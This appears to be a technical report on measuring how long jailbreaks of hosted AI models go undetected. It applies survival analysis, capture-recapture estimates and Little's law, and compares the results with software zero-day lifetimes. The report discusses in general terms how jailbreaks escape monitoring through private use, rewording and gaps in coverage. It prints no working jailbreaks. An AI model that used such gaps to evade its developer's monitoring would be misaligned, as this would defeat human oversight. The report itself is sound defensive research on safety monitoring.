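Model updates can end a jailbreak before the developer notices it. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that patches its safeguards every 24 hours, and note that someone with a universal jailbreak might get only a few useful queries before the patch removes it. When patches or new models come that often, lags may be short partly because jailbreaks stop working quickly. Suppose that detecting a jailbreak would take 90 days on average if it kept working, but that unrelated updates stop jailbreaks at the same rate. The developer will detect only half of them, with an average lag of 45 days. Counting the others as right-censored on the day they stopped working would recover the 90-day average, but only if the developer knows about them and the updates are just as likely to stop a well-hidden jailbreak as an obvious one.

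*Faults in Linux 2.6* studied coding errors, some of which were already there when its records began in December 2003. It calculated the survival curve once without those errors and three more times with different assumptions about when they began, including one in which they could have started at any time since January 1999. A developer could similarly calculate its typical lag with the uncertain first uses placed at the start of the logs, at the model's release, and in between, and report how much the answer changes.

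The methods above generally assume that the distribution of lags stays the same, but detection gets faster as developers improve their classifiers. Faster detection and right truncation are hard to tell apart because both leave recent jailbreaks with short lags. To separate them, the developer can compare jailbreaks from before and after an improvement, using the same maximum lag for both groups. For example, it can choose two periods that ended at least 30 days ago, keep only the jailbreaks it detected within 30 days of first use, and compare the share of each group that it detected within a week. Lagakos and colleagues also developed ways to compare groups.

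An improvement in monitoring can temporarily lengthen the average lag. If a developer runs a new classifier over its older flagged conversations and finds five jailbreaks from six months ago, it adds five lags of about 180 days to its records at once. A manager who looked only at the average would think monitoring had gotten worse.

The lags are also not independent, because one jailbreak produces many variants. Suppose the jailbreaks with lags of 3, 5 and 8 days in the ten-lag example were rewordings of one prompt, all detected on the same day. Counting them as one family with a lag of 8 days reduces the ten cases to eight. The exponential estimate then rises from 32.3 to 186 ÷ 4 = 46.5 days, and the Kaplan–Meier median rises from 20 to 26 days.

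Popular jailbreaks make this worse if the developer counts uses or accounts. Piet and colleagues found that certain templates on the jailbreak-sharing website went "viral" in 2023 and came to dominate their simulated daily samples. If the developer detects those templates quickly because many people use them, an average over all uses will mostly describe the popular templates. Counting each family once avoids this, though one classifier update can still catch several families on the same day. Artificial variants don't add independent cases either. Clymer and colleagues suggest giving edited versions of one jailbreak to several testers, which makes a test of patching less dependent on luck, but all the results still concern one original jailbreak.

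Finally, the developer will never detect some jailbreaks. The truncation methods describe only the lags of jailbreaks that the developer eventually detects, as Seaman and colleagues say of delays in general. If a tenth of all jailbreaks are never detected, their lags are infinite, and the mean lag over all jailbreaks is not meaningful. The median is still meaningful if the developer eventually detects more than half, but checking this requires an estimate of how many jailbreaks nobody has reported.

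Charniga and colleagues recommend publishing estimates both with and without the truncation correction, along with the sample size and a range for each. For the ten invented lags, the developer could write: "Of the ten jailbreaks we have detected, half had been in use for more than 20 days and four for more than 30. We can't tell how much longer those four lasted. The figures leave out jailbreaks we haven't detected, which probably include some with longer lags."

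## Estimating how many jailbreaks no one has reported

A developer may be able to estimate how many jailbreaks it hasn't detected by comparing the results of two separate searches. If both find mostly the same jailbreaks, there are probably few others in use, and the less the results overlap, the more there probably are. The capture-recapture method uses that overlap to estimate the number. The developer can then estimate how long jailbreaks go undetected on average, without knowing when any of them was first used.

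### From wildlife to jailbreaks

Biologists developed capture-recapture for animals they couldn't count one by one. The Danish fisheries biologist C.G. Johannes Petersen used it to estimate the size of a plaice population, and Frederick Charles Lincoln described a similar method in 1930. Suppose a biologist nets 100 fish in a lake, tags them and puts them back. A week later she nets 50, of which 10 have tags. Tagged fish are a fifth of the second catch, so the 100 she tagged are probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake, which gives an estimate of about 500.

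Epidemiologists count patients in the same way, but without tags. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains that each surveillance system acts as one round of netting, and that merging the systems' lists shows which patients appear on more than one. For jailbreaks, the lists can come from four channels.

| Channel | What counts as a find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty reports | Someone submits a jailbreak and the developer reproduces it | Narrow jailbreaks that earn no reward |
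| Traffic monitoring | A search of stored conversations finds a successful use | Uses that look harmless, and customers whose conversations the developer doesn't store |
| Outside red teams | Testers find the jailbreak on their own | Subjects that the developer didn't ask them to test |
| Forum watching | Staff find a working prompt in a public post | Jailbreaks that people keep private |

The developer first has to decide what to count. In the examples below, it counts jailbreak families that somebody was already using against the current model when the audit began and that the developer hadn't yet detected. Without the prior-use condition, a red team that invented ten methods during the audit would add ten jailbreaks that no other channel could have found. Every list has to follow the same rules. *Legionnaires’ disease*, a Belgian study of how many cases go unreported, used the same case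 definition, period and region for both of its lists.

### An audit with two channels

Suppose that in one short audit, bounty reports find 40 jailbreaks in use, traffic monitoring finds 30, and 12 are common to both. Monitoring found 12 of the bounty's 40, or 30%. If it finds 30% of all jailbreaks, its 30 finds imply a total of 100. This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

total = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

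The formula tends to give too high a total when the overlap is small, and no answer at all when the overlap is zero. Chapman's version corrects most of this by adding one to each count and subtracting one at the end:

total = (41 × 31) / 13 − 1 ≈ 97

The two channels found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 distinct jailbreaks out of an estimated total of about 97, so about 39 remain undetected. The 95% range for the total is roughly 75 to 144, which leaves 17 to 86 undetected. The range is wide because the estimate depends heavily on the number of jailbreaks both channels found, which is only 12. With nine shared finds, the estimated total would be 126, and with 15 it would be 78. The range accounts only for chance, so it is too narrow if the method's assumptions are wrong.

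### Adding a third channel

Checking whether the channels influence each other takes more than two lists, according to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review that recommends using three or more. Only one of the studies it covered used that many.

Suppose outside red teams also find 23 jailbreaks in use, ten of which neither of the other channels found.

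| Found by | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|
| All three channels | 4 |
| Bounty and monitoring only | 8 |
| Bounty and red teams only | 6 |
| Monitoring and red teams only | 3 |
| Bounty only | 22 |
| Monitoring only | 15 |
| Red teams only | 10 |
| None | Unknown |

Analysts usually fit a log-linear model to such counts, which treats the logarithm of each one as a sum of terms:

ln(expected count) = *u* + *b* + *t* + *r* + *bt* + *br* + *tr*

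The baseline *u* applies to every row. The model adds *b* for jailbreaks found by the bounty, *t* for those found by monitoring and *r* for those found by red teams. It also adds a term for each pair of channels that found the same jailbreak, such as *bt* (a single term, not a product) for the bounty and monitoring. These pair terms allow for jailbreaks found by one channel being more or less likely to be found by another. Only *u* applies to jailbreaks that no channel found, so *e*ᵘ estimates how many there are.

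Seven known counts can support at most seven terms, so the analyst has to leave something out. The usual choice is to omit any term for all three channels together. Leaving out some of the pair terms as well gives quite different answers:

| Links the model allows | Estimated undetected jailbreaks |
|---|---|
| None | 34 |
| Monitoring with each of the others | (22 × 10) / 6 ≈ 37 |
| Red teams with each of the others | (22 × 15) / 8 ≈ 41 |
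| Bounty with each of the others | (15 × 10) / 3 = 50 |
| All three pairs | (4 × 22 × 15 × 10) / (8 × 6 × 3) ≈ 92 |

The model without links fits the seven counts well, so the developer has little statistical reason to prefer another. But the model with all three links fits them exactly, and its estimate is almost three times as high. With so few jailbreaks, the developer can't tell from the data which estimate is closer to the truth.

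Much larger datasets can have the same problem. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) examined lists naming 192,551 problem drug users in England who were in treatment, on probation or under arrest for possession. Four models fitted the counts perfectly but estimated totals of 288,000, 373,200, 404,000 and 927,000. The usual rules for choosing a model favour the last, which implied that 2.7% of adults aged 15 to 64 used heroin or crack cocaine, a figure experts considered infeasible. With a prison list added, the best-fitting model estimated 1.6 million. The paper recommends choosing a model based on knowledge of how the lists are related, not on statistical fit alone.

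### Chao's lower bound

A developer with only one channel can still estimate a minimum. It divides what the channel saw into many samples, then counts the jailbreaks that appear in exactly one sample (singletons, *Q*₁) and in exactly two (doubletons, *Q*₂). If many appear only once, others probably don't appear at all. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a search for new species, gives the estimator of the statistician Anne Chao as approximately

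total = number found + *Q*₁² / (2*Q*₂)

Suppose the developer splits its accounts at random into 50 batches and searches each batch's traffic. Monitoring finds 30 jailbreaks, of which 12 appear in exactly one batch and six in exactly two. The estimated total is 30 + 12²/(2 × 6) = 42. If no jailbreak appeared in exactly two batches, the developer would replace the second term with *Q*₁(*Q*₁ − 1)/2, where *Q*₁ is the number of jailbreaks that appear in exactly one batch.

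The formula is accurate if the undetected jailbreaks are about as easy to find as the singletons. Some will be harder to find, so the true total is probably higher. Here the minimum of 42 is far below the 97 from two channels because every batch goes through the same monitoring, and searching more batches won't find a jailbreak that the classifier doesn't recognise.

### What makes the estimate too low or too high

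Capture-recapture assumes that the channels work independently, that every jailbreak is equally easy to find, that the developer matches the lists correctly and that the population stays the same during the audit. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of Norwegian registers, cites the view that nobody can directly test the first two assumptions. However, one can often work out whether an error would make the estimate too high or too low.

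The estimate is too low when finds in one channel lead to finds in another. A forum post may prompt a bounty report, or staff who have read a report may search the logs for the same jailbreak. Suppose monitoring found four of the 12 shared jailbreaks only because of bounty reports. Excluding those four, monitoring has 26 finds, eight of them shared, and the Lincoln–Petersen estimate rises from 100 to 130.

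Jones and colleagues call such cases "precaptured". They simulated a population of 200,000 in which two lists referred 20% and 30% of their members to a third list. A model that assumed the lists were independent gave an estimate of 154,400, and the model analysts would normally choose gave 173,800. A model that matched the pattern of referrals gave 198,900, but an analyst couldn't have chosen it without knowing about the referrals.

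Such links are common where the same people supply several lists. In the Belgian study, the microbiologists who provided the second list also had a legal duty to report cases to the first. A developer can reduce the problem by withholding bounty reports from the monitoring team until both lists are complete, while other staff work on fixes. It should also record how and when each channel learned of each jailbreak so it can remove referrals, as Jones and colleagues recommend.

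The estimate is too high when the channels tend to find different kinds of jailbreaks. Suppose 100 jailbreaks are in use, half for biology and half for fraud. The bounty pays mainly for biology jailbreaks, and monitoring is better at catching fraud.

| Subject | In use | Bounty finds | Monitoring finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 50 | 30 | 5 | 3 |
| Fraud | 50 | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 30 | 8 |

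Using the totals, the developer would estimate (40 × 30) / 8 = 150 jailbreaks. Calculating each subject separately gives the correct 50 and 50, or 100 in total. Gaps in a channel's coverage cause the same error. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* suggests that the loss of 3.5 months of one hospital's data may have had this effect. *Capture–Recapture Method for Estimating Annual Incidence of Imported Dengue, France, 2007–2010* had to account for a surveillance system that covered only part of the country for seven months a year. For a developer, the most likely gap is customers whose conversations it doesn't store, since people can report jailbreaks from those products but monitoring can't find them.

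Fixing a jailbreak also reduces the overlap, because monitoring can't find new successful uses afterwards. The developer should therefore search traffic from before the first fix.

Matching errors can raise or lower the estimate. If matching by exact text missed four of the 12 shared jailbreaks in the original audit, the estimate would rise from 100 to 150 and the number of distinct finds from 58 to 62. Wrongly matching three unrelated pairs would lower the estimate to 80. Matching by family avoids most missed matches, but defining families too broadly creates more false ones.

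Uneven findability is probably the most serious problem for jailbreaks, and it makes the estimate too low. Both channels tend to find the easy ones, so their lists overlap more than they would if all jailbreaks were equally easy to find. Here is a population that would produce exactly the counts in the original audit:

| Type | In use | Bounty finds | Monitoring finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
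| Easy to find | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Hard to find | 150 | 20 | 15 | 2 |
| Total | 180 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The developer would still estimate a total of about 100 jailbreaks when there were really 180, and 122 would be undetected instead of about 39. If the developer could tell the two types apart, it could estimate each separately, perhaps by grouping jailbreaks by how many accounts use them. That wouldn't help with a jailbreak that one careful person uses privately. No version of the method will count it if no channel has any chance of finding it.

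The jailbreaks in use can also change during the audit. Suppose the developer reads the bounty reports in the first week and searches traffic in the fourth. Each week, 75 jailbreaks are in use, but between the two weeks a quarter stop working and as many new ones appear. The bounty finds 40, of which 30 still work in the fourth week. Monitoring finds 30 of the 75 in use that week, including 12 that the bounty also found, so the estimate is again 100 instead of 75. Running both channels over the same few days avoids most of this error. In a longer audit, jailbreaks that last only a day or two are hard for any channel to find, which pushes the estimate down.

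### From the number undetected to the time undetected

Little's law, from the mathematics of queues, connects the number of jailbreaks with the discovery lag. If ten customers are in a shop on average and two arrive each minute, the average customer stays five minutes. For jailbreaks,

mean time undetected = number undetected / new jailbreaks per month

The developer doesn't know how many new jailbreaks people start using each month, but over a long period the average must be at least the number it detects, because some jailbreaks stop working or fall out of use before anyone notices them. Suppose the developer normally detects 25 a month, and the audit shows that 97 were undetected when the audit began. The mean time undetected is then at most 97/25, or about 3.9 months. If another ten a month ended unnoticed, the mean would be 97/35, or about 2.8 months.

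The 3.9-month limit also applies to the discovery lag, which is the average lag for jailbreaks that the developer eventually detects. These start at a rate of 25 a month, and they make up at most all 97 of the undetected jailbreaks. The 25 should be the developer's usual rate, excluding the burst of finds from the audit, and it has to count families, as the audit does.

This calculation is better than averaging the ages of the jailbreaks found in the audit, which would give too much weight to long-lasting ones. Suppose that each week people start using one jailbreak that lasts a week and another that lasts nine weeks. At any time ten are in use, nine of them long-lasting. Little's law gives 10/2 = 5 weeks, the true average duration.

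The law requires a steady state, in which the number of undetected jailbreaks is neither rising nor falling over a period much longer than the typical lag. A new model doesn't meet this condition because the number starts at zero and rises. Suppose people start using ten new jailbreaks a month, and the developer detects half of them after a week and the other half after a year. Two months after release, about 11 are undetected and the developer is detecting five a month. Dividing 11 by five gives a mean lag of 2.2 months, but the true mean is about six months.

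In the invented case from earlier sections, the model is four months old at detection. A mean lag of 3.9 months would require people to have started using nearly every jailbreak on release day, so the limit adds almost no information. The limit is more useful for a model that has been available for a year or more with little change to its monitoring.

The limit also depends on the accuracy of the count. The audit's range of 75 to 144 jailbreaks gives a limit between 3.0 and 5.8 months. If there were really 180, most of them hard to find, the limit would be 7.2 months. The count is too low when some jailbreaks are harder to find than others and when channels are linked, so 3.9 months isn't a safe maximum.

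### What software research shows about overlap

Nobody seems to have published a capture-recapture estimate of undetected jailbreaks. The closest language-model study found in a search is *SCARCE* (2026), which treats jailbreaks as rare events in a large group of users, with an adjustable fraction of adversarial users. It estimates how often jailbreaks happen, not how many different ones exist. Its test set covers about 2,000 harmful behaviours, most of them variants of about 200 originals, which the paper describes as too few to represent real users.

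Software engineers have used capture-recapture in code inspections. Several reviewers read the same code separately, and the overlap between the defects they find gives an estimate of how many remain. The conditions are better than in a jailbreak audit, because the code doesn't change and the reviewers can work without seeing each other's results. The method still has trouble when some defects are easier to find than others, since everyone notices the obvious ones.

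Researchers have published more data on how often separate parties find the same security flaw. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted vulnerabilities, mostly of high or critical severity, that at least two parties had reported independently.

| Software | Vulnerabilities | Found by at least two parties | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
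| Firefox, 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are the corrected figures from October 2017. The original version, published that July, said 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities were discovered at least twice within a year. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, explained that they had relied on duplicate labels in Chrome's database, many of which came from Google's automated testing tool or from one person reporting the same flaw repeatedly. They also withdrew a claim about the US National Security Agency. The original abstract had suggested that rediscovery of flaws the government kept secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year, but no public evidence shows what kinds of flaws the agency holds.

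The corrections show how false matches can exaggerate an overlap. The records also omit real matches. In 2014, two groups independently found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

Ablon and Bogart (2017) found much less overlap in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study that used data on more than 200 exploits from a private stockpile. After a year, outsiders had discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities. The rate was below 1% within 90 days and reached 40% over 14 years, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop and Herr and colleagues. By comparison, the rate at three months was 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android.

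Much of the difference probably comes from whose discoveries each study compared. Herr and colleagues compared flaws that people reported to the same company, while Ablon and Bogart compared a private stockpile with flaws that became public. Comparing bounty reports with red-team results is more like the first study, and comparing criminals' private jailbreaks with bounty reports is more like the second. If criminals' jailbreaks overlap with bounty reports as little as the stockpile overlapped with public flaws, a developer's lists would miss most private jailbreaks. But jailbreaks may be easier to rediscover than software flaws, at least on models where random combinations of public tricks often work, as FAR.AI found for Grok 4.5.

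The software data also suggest that some flaws are easier to find than others. Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes, told Herr and colleagues that people rediscovered 16.9% of flaws in its most severe category, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two categories. Researchers also don't search independently. Herr and colleagues note that anyone who followed the work of two well-known researchers could see that Microsoft's malware scanner was a good place to look for flaws.

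Finally, a fix limits the overlap between reports. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, but the records mostly stop once a patch is public, because reporting the flaw again then has little value. In Chrome, 1,603 vulnerabilities had one report and about 156 had exactly two. From these counts, Chao's formula would give an estimate of more than 8,000 undetected vulnerabilities, but that can't serve as a minimum, since some of the 1,603 might have had a second report if the patch had come later. A bounty that pays only the first finder also discourages duplicate reports, so a developer that plans to use capture-recapture should encourage them and keep recording them after the fix.

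## Software zero-day lifetimes as a comparison

There seem to be no published figures for how long jailbreaks are exploited before developers detect them, so a developer looking for a typical duration may turn to software security. A zero-day is a software vulnerability that attackers exploit before its vendor knows of it or has a fix. People who have one often keep it secret, as they do with some jailbreaks, because it loses much of its value once the vendor learns of it. Investigators usually work out when the attacks began only after someone has discovered them. Published lifetimes for zero-days range from a few days to nearly seven years, largely because researchers have measured different intervals.

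### Searching old downloads for the first attack

*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) measured something close to a discovery lag. Bilge and Dumitras worked at the antivirus company Symantec, which recorded the programs that consenting customers downloaded, whether or not a program looked suspicious at the time. The archive began in February 2008 and covered about 300 million files on 11 million computers.

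Bilge and Dumitras started with vulnerabilities that were already public and looked up the malware that Symantec had linked to each one. They used Symantec's antivirus records to get the hashes of files its products had detected as that malware. They then searched the download archive for those hashes and took the earliest download as the start of the attack. If it came before the vulnerability was publicly disclosed, they counted the vulnerability as a zero-day. A developer does much the same when it searches old conversations for a jailbreak it has just detected.

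The search found 18 zero-days, 11 of which nobody had recognised as zero-days before. The attacks lasted from 19 days to 30 months before disclosure, with a median of eight months and an average of 312 days. The dates listed for the 18 cases give an average of about 360 days, and it is unclear why the two averages differ.

The longest case was a flaw in the way Windows handled shortcut files. The worm Stuxnet made it famous, but the earliest file that the search linked to it dates from 13 February 2008, 885 days before disclosure on 17 July 2010. The archive itself was only days or weeks old at that point, so the attacks could have started earlier. Here are the 18 cases by year of disclosure, going by the listed dates:

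| Year of disclosure | Zero-days found | Average known duration | Longest duration the archive could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2 | 159 days | About 11 months |
| 2009 | 8 | 227 days | About 23 months |
| 2010 | 6 | 506 days | About 35 months |
| 2011 | 2 | 657 days | About 47 months |

At least part of the increase probably comes from the archive having more history to search, though attackers may also have become better at hiding during these years. Because the archive's history is limited, Bilge and Dumitras treat their durations as lower bounds. A developer whose logs cover only a short period can likewise underestimate how long a jailbreak was exploited.

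Some of the start dates could also be too early. Symantec linked certain vulnerabilities to several worms. If a worm's writers added an exploit after it had started spreading, the oldest file in the family would be older than the first attack on the flaw. This may have affected both attacks that Bilge and Dumitras date to February 2008, since both involve several worms. Defining a jailbreak family too broadly causes the same error.

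The interval also doesn't end exactly at detection. Bilge and Dumitras stop counting at public disclosure because they usually couldn't tell when the vendor learned of a flaw, which is often earlier. They cite an estimate that 80% of the vulnerabilities of 2007 had been discovered more than 30 days before disclosure. Some of the 312 days may therefore come after the vendor found out.

"Before We Knew It" reports that its method missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had identified in the same period. Most of those attacks used polymorphic malware, whose files differ from copy to copy, so the hashes didn't match. Reworded jailbreaks cause the same problem. The method also tends to miss attacks on a few chosen organisations. Eight of the 18 zero-days it found turned up on three or fewer of the 11 million computers, so their start dates depend on a handful of downloads.

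After disclosure, attacks increased 2 to 100,000 times. The comparison is rough because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards, but this change of measure is unlikely to explain the largest increases. Extrapolating backwards from such growth would put the start of exploitation close to disclosure and miss the months of low-level use before it.

Public records would have been just as misleading. Vulnerability databases listed a public exploit's release date in only four of the 18 cases. Each of those dates was within a day of disclosure, although the attacks had begun 8 to 30 months earlier. The first public post about a jailbreak that people kept private may be equally late.

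### Exploits in a private stockpile

The exploits in the stockpile that Ablon and Bogart studied had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years (2,521 days), about eight times Bilge and Dumitras's average. A quarter of them lasted no more than about 1.5 years, and a quarter lasted more than 9.5. The report also gives a range of 5.39 to 8.84 years, which is presumably the uncertainty in the average. It describes this as the likely lifetime of any given exploit, but half of the exploits fell outside even the wider range of 1.5 to 9.5 years.

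Ablon and Bogart measure a zero-day's lifetime from the day a researcher privately finds the flaw to the day it becomes publicly known. The researcher still has to write a working exploit, which took a median of 22 days, and find a buyer. One group of exploit developers estimated that half of its exploits went unused. A flaw may therefore first be exploited long after its measured lifetime begins, or never.

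A flaw's recorded lifetime also continues if someone else finds it and uses it in secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point, noting that critics of government stockpiles mostly want to know how often adversaries rediscover a flaw, which differs from how often it becomes public. It also describes the dataset as small and potentially idiosyncratic.

When Ablon and Bogart stopped collecting data in March 2016, 66 of the slightly more than 200 exploits still relied on flaws that the public didn't know about and defenders were still looking for, so their lifetimes hadn't ended. The life expectancy comes from an exponential model fitted to only 14 years of data, which makes the estimate for the longest lifetimes depend on the choice of model.

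Software developers removed 21 of the flaws through ordinary revisions to the code, without anyone recognising them as vulnerabilities. Model updates can end jailbreaks in the same way. Exploits that the group bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, possibly because more people knew about them. Jailbreaks that circulate in a private chat server may be short-lived for the same reason.

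### Exploitation dates in public catalogues

More recent figures are much lower. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy report that Charrier and Weiner, writing for the security firm Mandiant, tracked 138 exploited vulnerabilities disclosed in 2023, 97 of which attackers exploited as zero-days. The average time to exploit was five days. This average measures how quickly attackers act. A developer can't use it to estimate how long attackers go unnoticed, because the time to exploit ends when the attacks start, which is when the discovery lag begins. Charrier and Weiner also consider their figures conservative, because organisations rarely publish the date of first exploitation, or give only the month or quarter.

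Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's November 2026 study shows how little can be calculated from public records. For each of 3,758 exploited vulnerabilities, they looked for the earliest evidence of exploitation and the earliest evidence of a patch.

| Group | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Evidence of exploitation | 3,758 |
| Dated evidence of both exploitation and a patch | 590 (15.7%) |
| Left after removing days when a catalogue added a large batch | 455 |
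| Of these, patch dated before exploitation | 307 |
| Same day, order unknown | 89 |
| Patch dated after exploitation | 59 |

In the 59 cases where the patch came after exploitation, the median gap was 7.6 days. This is mostly the time from a catalogue entry to a distributor's fix, rather than the time attackers typically have before a fix. For 50 of the 59, the exploitation date is the day a catalogue listed the vulnerability. For 42, the patch date comes from Red Hat, which distributes software that others have often written and may release its fix later than the original developer.

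A late listing makes the gap too short and a late patch record makes it too long, so the true exposure could be longer or shorter than the result. In the five cases where someone observed an attack first-hand, the median gap was 22.7 days, about three times as long, but five cases are too few to generalise from.

Most of the exploitation dates, 2,401 out of 3,756, come from catalogue entries. Another 875 are first-hand observations, nearly all from honeypots, which are decoy computers that record attacks on themselves. A honeypot can't record attacks from before it was switched on. Of all the dates, 1,041 fall on days when someone published or imported a backlog. For example, the US government's cybersecurity agency listed 287 vulnerabilities on 3 November 2021, the day its catalogue opened. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy note that exploitation often began years before such a listing.

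The same problem explains the 307 vulnerabilities that attackers seem to have first exploited after a patch came out, a median of 188 days later. In most of these cases, a catalogue listed the vulnerability long after its patch, so attackers probably didn't wait six months to exploit it.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also made such an error and corrected it. In their first measurement, 40% of the exploitation dates were actually the dates when someone had published exploit code, because a collection tool had stored both in the same way. Correcting this cut the number of vulnerabilities apparently exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86, and the median gap between exploitation and a later patch from 39.5 to 10.6 days. They could find the mistake because they had kept the source of every date.

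Official disclosure dates can be late too. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) compared the dates in the US National Vulnerability Database with the earliest trace of each flaw on GitHub. Of 20,951 vulnerabilities with an earlier trace, 3,228 (15.4%) had an official date at least a year after it. In a sample of 94 of these slow cases, the median time to a patch was nine days, but the median time to public disclosure was 619 days.

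In all these sources, the date given is often when the event was recorded rather than when it happened. A developer's own incident files can have the same problem. Suppose its staff run a new classifier over a year of flagged conversations and open 40 incident records in one afternoon. Anyone who later treats the opening dates as dates of first use will conclude that 40 jailbreaks appeared on one day. Each record should therefore give the date of the conversation, the date someone recognised the jailbreak, and the source of each date.

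### The 34-day window and the age of a flaw

Another recent figure seems to contradict Bilge and Dumitras, but it may measure how long flaws took to patch. *Zero Day Attacks* (Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju, 2026) reports a mean "zero-day window" of 34.2 days and a median of nine, with a range from 1 to 834. It doesn't define the window, but it takes the figures from patch timelines and then discusses how many vulnerabilities had a patch within a week of disclosure. The figures appear to come from a list of discovery and patch dates kept by Project Zero, a Google team that finds and tracks zero-days.

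If so, the window is the time to a fix. Jibunoh and colleagues compare it with Bilge and Dumitras's average of about ten months, but the ten months end at about the point where the 34 days begin. Jibunoh and colleagues also give the share of vulnerabilities with a patch within seven days as 47.7%, or 63 out of 344, but 63 out of 344 is 18%. The percentage is probably correct, since it fits a median of nine days better.

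A flaw's age is also easy to confuse with how long it was exploited. Jibunoh and colleagues note that Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a common logging library, had been in affected systems for more than eight years before its disclosure, and that Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. Both ages are measured from when the faulty code first appeared. They set an upper limit on how long anyone could have exploited the flaw, as a model's release date does for a jailbreak, but they aren't evidence that anyone exploited it.

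### How jailbreaks differ from zero-days

A software vulnerability is a defect in particular code, identified by a public catalogue number. Attackers may exploit it with thousands of different files, but investigators can check whether each file uses the same defect. A jailbreak family has no equivalent, because the developer decides which prompts belong to it. In the invented case, the minimum lag was 24 days when counting only the exact text and 118 days when counting the general technique. Researchers who date a zero-day rarely have to choose between definitions that give such different results.

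Fixes also work differently for software and models. A software patch removes the flaw from every computer that installs it, but many people install patches late. When Bilge and Dumitras did their study, 58% of the antivirus signatures linked to the zero-days they examined were still detecting attacks. A developer that hosts its own model can change it for all users at once, but the change may stop only some jailbreaks in the family. If someone then rewords the jailbreak so that it works again, the developer should record the time until it notices the new version as a separate interval, because adding it to the original lag would count time after the developer already knew about the family.

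Evidence of zero-day attacks lasts longer than evidence of jailbreaks. Attackers leave files on their victims' computers, and security companies keep their own records of those files. Bilge and Dumitras could search four years of downloads. If Symantec had kept only 30 days of records, as many developers do with ordinary logs, they could have dated the start of only one of the 18 attacks, which lasted 19 days. For the other 17, they could have said at most that the lag was more than 30 days. A jailbreak often leaves nothing on a victim's computer, because the person using it is the attacker and any harm happens later and somewhere else.

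However, every use of a hosted model passes through the developer's systems or a reseller's. Symantec saw only a sample of the world's computers, so it could easily have missed an attack on a single company. A developer that searches its logs before they are deleted has a better chance of finding the true first use than Symantec had.

Zero-days are also harder to find than many jailbreaks. Bilge and Dumitras put the price of a new vulnerability in 2012 at $5,000 to $250,000, and Ablon and Bogart report estimates that between 300 and 3,000 researchers worldwide have the highest level of skill. Some jailbreaks take minutes and need no programming, and people tend to post or report the easy ones sooner. Lags for easily broken models are therefore probably shorter than zero-day lifetimes. This argument is weaker for models that take specialists days to break, because few people may know a working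 method and they have more reason to keep it secret.

People use the same software for years, but a model may be only a few months old when the developer detects a jailbreak. In the invented case, the lag can't exceed 121 days. Of the 18 attacks in Bilge and Dumitras, 16 lasted longer than that, going by the dates listed there.

### Which figures can serve as a prior

A prior is an estimate of the lag made before considering the evidence about a particular jailbreak. It matters most when there is little such evidence.

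| Published figure | Interval it measures | Use for a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 312 days on average | Earliest known malicious file to public disclosure | A weak prior for private jailbreaks of long-lived models |
| 6.9 years on average | Private discovery to public knowledge | Not a prior for the lag, because it doesn't start at first use |
| 5 days on average | Time until attackers exploit a vulnerability | Not a prior for the lag, because it ends at first use |
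| 7.6 days, median | Mostly catalogue listing to a distributor's fix | None |
| 9 days, median, and 34.2, mean | Apparently discovery to patch | A comparison for the time from detection to fix |

Even for the time to a fix, developers have more direct evidence, such as Anthropic's estimate that adjusting its classifiers takes 1–10 days. The zero-day figure is mainly a reminder that a few cases can take many times longer than the median.

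Only the 312-day average measures roughly the right interval, and the spread of the attacks behind it is more useful than the average. The middle half of the 18 attacks lasted from about 170 to 500 days, and the longest lasted 47 times as long as the shortest. A reasonable prior for a private jailbreak of a two-year-old model could have a median of several months and a wide range on both sides. A developer using this prior should say that the data come from Windows malware of 2008 to 2011.

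These data are almost no help for a newer model. Only two of the 18 attacks, which lasted 19 and 56 days, would fit within the 121 days of the invented case, and two cases can't show which part of that period is most likely. The developer can still learn from the study that secret use can last for as long as the records go back, so it should spread its prior over the whole time since release instead of concentrating it in the last few weeks. If a jailbreak was public early on, the developer can give shorter lags more weight.

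The developer should also halve and double the prior's median to see how much the estimated lag changes. If the lag changes nearly in proportion, the estimate comes mostly from the old malware data, and the developer should report only the limits its own records support.

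## Detection-time metrics from security operations, and planted tests

Security teams measure how long an intruder stays in an organisation's computers before anyone notices. This interval starts and ends at nearly the same points as a jailbreak's discovery lag, and firms publish new figures for it every year. But these intrusions differ from jailbreaks in important ways. A developer can learn more about its own monitoring from planted tests, in which its staff start using a jailbreak and so know the date of first use.

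### Three measures

Dwell time is the time from an intruder's first access to detection. Mean time to detect is the average dwell time over many incidents, although some teams measure from the first alert instead. Mean time to respond is usually the time from detection to containment of the intruder. For a jailbreak, the closest equivalents are the discovery lag and the time from detection to fix.

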